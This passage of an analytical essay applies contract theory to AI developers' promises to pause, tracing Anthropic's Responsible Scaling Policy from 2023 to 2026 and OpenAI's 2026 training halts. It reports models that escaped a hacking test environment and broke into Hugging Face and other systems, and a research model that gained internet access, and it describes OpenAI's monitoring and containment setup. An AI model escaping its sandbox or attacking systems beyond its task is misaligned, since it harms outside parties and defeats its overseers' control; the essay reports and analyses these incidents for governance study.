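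This protection comes from the agent keeping its findings private, so it may not last if the developer can read the agent's working notes. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) shows that a principal who can't commit will cut all later bonuses to the minimum as soon as the agent reveals an intermediate finding, so the agent would have done better to keep the finding to itself.

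Approval rules offer a more encouraging case. In McClellan's model, the regulator lowers its standard of evidence because the drug company pays for the tests and can quit. If the company could commit to staying, the regulator would never change the standard. Instead, the regulator holds the standard steady until the results are so poor that the company is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the tests going. The regulator never raises the standard again, and if the results get bad enough, it lets the company quit.

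The regulator can follow this plan without being able to bind itself in advance. Whatever the tests have shown, any other plan that helped one side would hurt the other, so they have nothing to renegotiate. The drawback is that long trials end in more mistaken approvals, a pattern McClellan finds in the record of the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator may have planned from the start to lower its standard, so a falling standard is not always a broken promise. But McClellan's regulator is separate from the company and wants to approve only good drugs, whereas a developer that lowers its own safety standard is both the regulator and the company.

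Attar and colleagues go furthest, and recover everything that full commitment would achieve. Their contract makes it expensive for the principal to propose a change. In the contractor example, it would work like this:

1. If the employer proposes new terms, the contractor may secretly ask for a coin toss under the old contract, and only the contractor sees the result.
2. Heads lowers the old contract's pay to $16,000 for success and nothing for failure. Tails raises it to $64,000 and $16,000.
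3. The contractor then accepts or rejects the employer's proposal.

If the employer offers the flat $25,000, the contractor asks for the toss, accepts the offer after heads and rejects it after tails. The employer then pays $25,000 after heads and an average of $52,000 after tails. That averages $38,500, more than the $28,000 it would have paid by leaving the contract alone. The employer therefore makes no offer, and the contractor has no reason to slack off in the hope of one. The contract reveals the secret messages only when it pays out, so the employer can't tailor an offer to them. Attar and colleagues show that existing blockchain software could run such a contract without a trusted outsider.

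### The case for flexibility

A developer might reply that it shouldn't bind itself this tightly in a field it understands poorly. The example partly supports this. When the rival's release raised the value of a solution to 150, a lab that stopped on day 22.3 anyway gave up only 2.2. If the value had risen to 1,000, perhaps because the solution made a new medicine possible, the lab would have lost about 140 by stopping. Continuing would have done outsiders about 66 in extra harm, which is less than the lab's loss, so the world would have been better off if the run had continued.

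*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this trade-off in a person who plans how much to save. When making the plan, the person values spending c and saving k for later at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from each. The number θ (theta) represents how pressing present needs are, which the person learns only when the time comes to spend. At that moment the person is tempted to overspend and acts on θU(c) + βW(k), where β (beta) is less than 1, so savings count for too little. A plan that lets the person spend more in a real emergency also lets them give in to temptation, while a rigid plan prevents both.

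If the probabilities of different levels of need meet a certain condition, the best rule sets a minimum amount of saving and lets people choose freely above it. The stronger the temptation to spend, the higher the minimum. People with the most urgent needs get no extra freedom, because they would always spend more than their earlier selves would have approved.

The same mathematics applies to a government inclined to overspend, for which the best rule is a spending cap. It also applies to people who ignore how their choices affect others, where the rule compensates for those ignored effects. For a research run, the equivalent would be a last permitted day, with the developer free to stop sooner. The more harm the developer ignores, the earlier that day should be.

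Later work complicates the rule but doesn't overturn the trade-off. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of the original results and showed that the best plan can include "money burning", a deliberately wasteful penalty. A developer could copy this by allowing extensions only with a painful penalty. Halac and Yared, who study government budget rules, add that no such rules can prescribe the right policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be best.

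These arguments favour giving a developer some discretion within a limit, but not letting it move the limit whenever it sees a reason to. The new medicine and the rival's release both make a solution more valuable to the lab, and a lab under pressure will find it easy to describe the competitive reason as though it were the medical one. Amador and colleagues point out that the dilemma would disappear if an outsider could verify how great the need was, because the rule could then allow exceptions only for real emergencies. The case for flexibility is therefore strongest when the developer lets someone else judge whether an emergency is real.

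### The missing promisee

Changing any of the contracts above requires the consent of both parties. A developer's stopping rule for its own agent involves no other party, so the developer can rewrite it without anyone else's consent.

In *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, Gretschko and Wambach distinguish renegotiation, where an agent who dislikes the principal's new offer can keep the old contract, from cases where the principal has no commitment power and the agent loses that option. AI agents are in the second situation because they hold no contract that a court would enforce. The coin toss proposed by Attar and colleagues can't help them, because it works only if the old contract stays in force until the agent agrees to replace it. Attar and colleagues say the device doesn't generally carry over to settings where one party can withdraw the contract alone.

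Giving the agent a veto would achieve little anyway. The optimistic agent wanted to run until day 30.4, so it would have agreed to every extension the lab proposed. A rule can be renegotiation-proof between a lab and its agent and still do nothing to protect the people the run puts at risk. In the example, those people stand to lose 14 from an extension that brings the lab 2.2. If they could act together, they could pay the lab 5 to stop on time, and both sides would be better off. But they are scattered and may not know about the run, and paying the lab to keep its promise would encourage it to threaten to break the next one.

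A promisee receives a promise and has standing to object if the other side breaks it. When a developer publishes a stopping rule, it is hard to say who the promisee is. Investors receive the promise in a sense, but many of them would profit if the developer continued. Customers want safe products but also better ones. The public bears much of the risk but is not party to any agreement with the developer.

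Economic models usually include a promisee and a consequence for breaking the promise. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), for example, a principal that breaks its promise faces whatever remedy the law imposes, regardless of what the contract said. A court transfers a borrower's assets to the lender, and a government buyer pays a penalty set by statute. A developer that abandons its own voluntary rule may face no such remedy unless a law or a contract with an outside party provides one.

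People without legal rights can still punish a broken promise by withdrawing their cooperation. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) models a principal who deals with several agents over many periods and may break past promises. The worst the agents can do in return is stop telling the principal what they know. A developer most needs the cooperation of its own researchers, who could leave or become less candid, and of the officials and outside testers who share information with it.

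In the model, this threat works because every agent can see when the principal breaks a promise. Few people outside a developer could see a broken promise about a single research run. Changes to a published safety framework are easier to detect, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

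## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. It keeps the old versions online, so anyone can trace the pause clause, its promise to halt training or deployment under a stated condition, from the first wording to its removal in February 2026.

### The clause of September 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, such as Claude 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. For each level, the policy listed the security measures Anthropic needed before training such a model and the further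 safeguards it needed before releasing one. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements.

Anthropic would test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power the same model would have needed if training methods had never improved. The company aimed to design its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and still be only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

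If a model triggered a test before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test was too cautious, wrote a better one and updated the policy. Otherwise, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

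Few developers have published a stopping rule as complete as this one, which had a trigger, a timetable for checking it, a required action and a condition for starting again. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying customers with existing models during one. Both measures would have made the promise to pause easier to keep. The current version of the policy has no equivalent of the financial promise.

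The main weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rule. To rewrite it, Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Under an emergency exception, Anthropic might also loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, for example if a rogue state was racing towards catastrophe.

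Anthropic wasn't close to meeting the condition for a halt in 2023. It had tested a model similar to Claude 2 and found it below level 3, though it thought the next generation might qualify. Anthropic gave up little by making the promise at that point and got some credit for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

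### Looser tests and a narrower standard

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A halt would now follow if a model reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers duties under the policy, before Anthropic had the matching safeguards. The softening was mostly in how the company would find out whether this had happened:

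- The interval between full rounds of testing grew from three months to six.
- Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- An informal estimate replaced the sixfold safety margin.
- Early signs of autonomous replication, which would have put a model at level 3 in 2023, now led only to more testing and faster preparation.

Anthropic had practical reasons for these changes. Its teams had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests, and the science of testing couldn't support a precise safety margin. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted to a few shortfalls, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and not designing its tests in one domain around the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

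A three-day delay is trivial, but most of the changes made the decision to pause depend on the company's own judgement instead of a test result, and judgement is easier to bend under pressure. Anthropic was not close to pausing at the time, since it believed its models were still below the thresholds for harm.

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. It said it did so because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. The 2023 policy would have required it to define the tests for level 4 before training its first level-3 model. Less than two months after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level-3 safeguards. By then it had written some thresholds beyond level 3, including two for AI research, so the old promise might have delayed Anthropic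 only briefly or not at all.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It kept the general commitment but changed a footnote about security. The level-3 standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees secretly working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop either group from stealing a model.

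This was probably the closest the clause came to forcing a halt. Anthropic was about to have to meet its level-3 security standard, and its commitment would have required it to hold the model back if it failed. About a week before the standard took effect, Anthropic made it easier to meet. It argued that the main danger at level 3 was many ordinary users getting past a model's safeguards, which doesn't require theft, and that few employees were capable of theft. In 2023, however, it had given theft by a malicious actor as the main reason for level-3 security. Anthropic may have learned something in between, but outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting the standard or avoiding a halt without knowing whether it would have failed the earlier version.

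The promise never led to a halt, but it affected what Anthropic built. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) in time for level 3. A pause clause can work without being invoked, but only if the team believes the company would stop its work over late safeguards. That belief gives the team a strong reason to finish them on time.

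### The removal of the clause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The company was already writing such reports, so crossing this threshold alone might not have made it pause. Crossing the higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was more likely to lead to a pause.

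Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safety requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy no longer includes the unconditional promise to pause, though an appendix keeps some promises to delay that depend on what rivals do.

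Anthropic gave its reasons in a post published with the new version (Anthropic, 2026). The first was that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and US federal policy had made little progress on safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company acting alone could meet the requirements for the highest levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help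 from national security agencies.

Ambiguity is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. The 2023 policy already required Anthropic to pause while it investigated an unclear result, and Anthropic says it kept taking precautions in unclear cases. Its doubts about the highest levels are more persuasive. If a company can't build the safeguards needed to end a pause, the pause will never end, so the company has in effect promised to leave the field.

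Whether a pause would make the world safer depends on rivals. Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. Suppose that Anthropic's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and the work of each of three rivals carries 2%, for a total of about 7%. A pause would remove Anthropic's 1%, so it would reduce the total unless it raised the rivals' combined risk from about 6% to about 7% or more, perhaps because they raced harder or lost the benefit of Anthropic's research. Anthropic does not estimate how large this effect would be, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

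Anthropic had foreseen a version of this argument in 2023 and rejected it. In a footnote to version 1.0, it warned against a "race to the bottom" and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Anthropic had known from the start that it would have rivals, but it had become less hopeful that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time its models reached the higher levels. The promise had always depended partly on that hope, though the pause clause didn't mention it.

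Critics, including Mowshowitz and other writers on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The company's documents partly support them. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it expected the level-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and that it expected most updates to be "incremental". It describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite". But the company had also written in 2023 that the policy would probably change, and it made this change by the published procedure. Readers had good reason to expect revisions, but little reason to expect Anthropic to drop the central promise.

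Anthropic's best defence is that it made the change openly. It considered keeping the clause and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. An honest withdrawal is better than a promise with no content, because outsiders at least know that the promise no longer holds. But the withdrawal also fits the pattern of a plan that isn't time-consistent. Anthropic promised to stop when stopping was a distant prospect, and withdrew the promise, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels".

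### What replaced it

Anthropic replaced the clause with three new arrangements. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which the company grades itself. The goals include unconventional research into security and a complete record of important AI development work. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments". It can revise them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has fallen behind. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals.

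Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. In each one, it must assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to respond. If they want to proceed mainly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

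The third arrangement is external review. At least one outside organisation must see the full report if it covers a model that has reached the threshold for AI-accelerated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish its comments within 30 days.

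Anthropic began trying out external review before the rule required it. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its review of the part of the February risk report on automated research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

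A pause clause would have given a finding like this some force, because a developer that can't show that a model is below a threshold might have to stop. Under version 3.0, a bad review embarrasses Anthropic and perhaps leads to a better report. The new arrangements give outsiders more information than they had in 2023, but let Anthropic decide how to respond.

### Reputation as an enforcer

A company that can rewrite its promises may still keep them if people would trust it less afterwards. Suppose that a halt would cost a developer a single sum H, and that being known for keeping its word brings it extra profit of T a year. If the developer discounts future profit at a rate r, and the chance that people notice a broken promise and react to it is q, it should keep the promise when

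H < q·T/r

If T is $1 billion a year and r is 10%, a permanent loss of trust would cost the developer $10 billion. A developer that is sure to be caught breaking its promise will therefore accept a halt that costs $6 billion, but not one that costs $15 billion. If the chance that anyone will notice and react is only 50%, the expected loss falls to $5 billion, and the developer will refuse the $6 billion halt too.

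Under this formula, reputation might protect small promises better than large ones. The cost of a halt grows with the company's revenue and the value of its next model, so it is likely to be highest when a model is most capable. Future trust is also valuable only if the company survives, so a developer has less to gain from it if it expects to lose to its rivals by stopping. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 filing as expressing that expectation.

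Open amendments also make a promise hard to enforce, because people may not agree that it has been broken. The February 2026 change was public, but those who accepted Anthropic's argument about rivals saw it as a sensible correction and had no reason to punish the company for it.

The public figures show no obvious loss of customers afterwards. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the S-1, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, $11.6 billion of it in the second quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, the first full quarter under the new policy. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, but doesn't connect this with the policy.

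Investors also kept funding Anthropic. It had raised $141 billion in total by the time of the filing, and its share sale in November added more than half that amount.

These figures can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the clause. It might have grown even faster, though that is hard to believe. More likely, most customers choose a model for what it can do, and those who care about safety promises had no obvious rival with a firmer promise to move to. In the formula, q was small. It is less clear whether Anthropic lost any staff over the change.

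The loss may have been mainly among people who follow AI safety closely. In October, Mowshowitz wrote that the S-1 played down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Such doubts don't show up in revenue, but they could still matter if Anthropic later needs governments or rivals to believe a new promise, for instance as part of a joint slowdown.

### The versions since February

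Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. None of these versions restores the unconditional promise, so they would require Anthropic to halt only in the situations described in the appendix on rivals.

The first revision, on 2 April, came closest to addressing the subject. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations that the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That freedom isn't a promise to pause, and a company with no policy would have it too.

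Version 3.2, later in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to ask for external reviews and to approve the reviewers. On 26 May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons so that it applies to models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic agreed to disclose each redaction in its public reports. It also narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. That may weaken an internal check, although 200 readers is still many for a secret document. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

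### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold that bears most directly on research agents has changed twice since February.

| Version | When Anthropic considers the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and could accelerate further |
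| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended period before AI gave much help, and further acceleration must seem likely |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) currently defines a competitive cost as at most five times the cost of the human staff. The second route applies if Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling and a substantial part of it plausibly comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from hiring more people or buying more computers.

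Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold requires something like that in a single year. Doubling progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

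The July revision made the threshold harder to reach when Anthropic may have been close to it. A month later, the company's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and although Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, the company still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

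METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't.

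The timing of the July revision, like the footnote of May 2025, raises the suspicion that Anthropic was trying to avoid crossing its own threshold. This time there is some evidence against that. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and that it shouldn't apply if AI's help merely offset a slowdown from other causes. More importantly, the company declared the threshold met four months later, under the stricter wording. It wouldn't have done so if it were trying to avoid the threshold, although it had less reason to avoid this one because crossing it could no longer trigger a halt.

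### METR's assessment of November 2026

On the same day as its review, METR released a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers.

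The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If that is right, the threshold's requirement about the cause of the doubling is easily met.

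The finding covers only tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work may have been slower. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of the case. That judgment still deserves considerable weight, because METR had far greater access than outsiders normally get and took no payment from Anthropic.

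### The threshold is met

Zinner used the drafts of Anthropic's S-1 to trace how quickly the company's position changed that autumn. The first draft, on 26 October, warned investors that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by "what we expect from future models".

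Anthropic's statement was a forecast. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two are consistent because the policy allows the company to count a doubling that it expects. This rule is reasonable because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a developer that waited for them would act too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast because its basis is secret. Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

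For a threshold of this importance, the consequences were mild. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

- carry out ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- examine the behaviour of its models systematically, including by studying their inner workings
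- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with external review

None of these measures is a halt. Anthropic had also already begun much of this work, since several items match goals in the February roadmap. It is uncertain whether even the duty to obtain external review applies yet. That duty applies to reports covering a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, but the company based its November decision on future models and its overall pace. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this threshold, including security strong enough to withstand leading states, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

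A similar finding would have had more serious consequences a year earlier. The 2025 versions included a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and Anthropic would have had to stop training and deploying models that met it unless the required safeguards were in place. The two thresholds differ in wording, and Anthropic might have built the safeguards in time. But in February 2026 it was already warning that it might be impossible to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone, so a halt was a real possibility.

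Anthropic has since hinted at a different kind of limit. The Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, notes that Anthropic also stated in the amendment of 2 November that it has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Such a limit would restrict an agent's discretion and might be easier to keep than a promise to stop, because Anthropic could go on using Claude for research under human supervision. So far, Anthropic has only described its plans, which it could change as it changed the clause.

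No version of the policy has ever limited how long a single research agent may work or how much it may spend. The nearest provision requires Anthropic to cover in its next risk report any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An agent working at the speed of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort could start and finish eight such runs before the analysis was due.

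## OpenAI's critical threshold and the training halts of 2026

OpenAI still had a pause clause in the summer of 2026, five months after Anthropic removed its own. Between July and October, OpenAI halted parts of its research and training five times. It also decided to release the model that had prompted some of those halts.

### What OpenAI promised to do at "Critical"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches Critical also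 needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI defines Critical as "fully automated AI R&D". The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", and the late sign is progress at five times the speed of 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is a jump like the one between o1 and o3, two of its earlier models, in four weeks.

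The instruction at Critical is almost the same for all three abilities. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, the halt could end once OpenAI had written a standard down. The general duty to have adequate safeguards during development mostly prevents this, but OpenAI judges what is adequate. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

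If "several months" means three, OpenAI could produce three new generations of models before it met the late sign of self-improvement and had to stop. That progress would have taken more than a year at the pace of 2024. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is much easier to reach, but reaching it doesn't lead to a halt.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, relied more on test scores. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked having separate limits for release and further training. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that OpenAI also had to repeat the tests at least every time a model's effective compute doubled. The post first praised the framework,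 then withdrew most of the praise and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped both the scores and the timetable. It now tests models before release, and tests them during development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had loosened its testing in similar ways six months earlier. The 2023 rules required a model above the limit to score better before work on it could continue, whereas version 2 requires OpenAI to be satisfied with its own safeguards. OpenAI also has some room to adjust those safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. It wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

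### The halts of July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models with their safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, as the company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

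OpenAI's first halt followed immediately. It stopped its most advanced models from working on any run in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the stopped work item by item. Some of it resumed under the new controls and some needed further changes, so the halt has no single end date. Of the 2026 halts, this one came closest to stopping research agents altogether, because an agent that can't run code or use tools can do very little research.

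The second halt resulted from tests of Astra, a then-unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, and that OpenAI still meant to release Astra.

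On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed two more halts. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It did not give the exact dates. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was also on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Many Astra workloads also remained paused. Customers could still use OpenAI's products, and other research continued.

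OpenAI restarted the largest run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, ten days after announcing the delay. It disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

### The September pause

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause also covered internal use of those models, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists it among the activities that later resumed. The pause was public by 29 September, when 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentioned it.

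OpenAI used the time to cut training off from the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites and programs use, and OpenAI reported it to the tool's maintainers.

Training resumed on 1 October, at most eleven days after it had stopped. OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have believed training was still paused. Such a delay matters little if the only aim is to secure OpenAI's own systems, but it matters more if rivals or governments are supposed to base their decisions on whether OpenAI has stopped.

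### The 30-minute rule

Under a rule OpenAI published in August, staff should pause an activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This is the last step of a longer process. First, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole course of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors first detecting the activity, and the staff's 30 minutes start after that.

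An activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors first detected it. A large group of agents can do a lot in that time. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's agents wrote about 1.5 billion tokens an hour on average.

A rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue can change the decision. Suppose a pause would waste $50,000 of computing, and a real breach would do $10 million of damage, of which OpenAI would bear $3 million. If staff think there is a 1% chance that the alarm is real, the expected damage is $100,000, so they should pause. But OpenAI's share of that is $30,000, and a manager who counted only that share would continue. Under the rule, the team pauses anyway, because being 99% sure that the alarm is false isn't conclusive. If the company ignores some of the harm to outsiders, the rule partly corrects for that.

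It covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August OpenAI has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for any other purpose. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company mainly monitored the work it thought riskiest, and some runs with tools were not monitored.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the computing that models use to produce their output). At that rate, monitoring a project on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort, which Willison estimated cost about $6.5 million, would add about $1.3 million. A developer pays this cost every day, whether or not anything goes wrong, and in that respect it is better evidence of seriousness than a promise about an emergency that may never happen.

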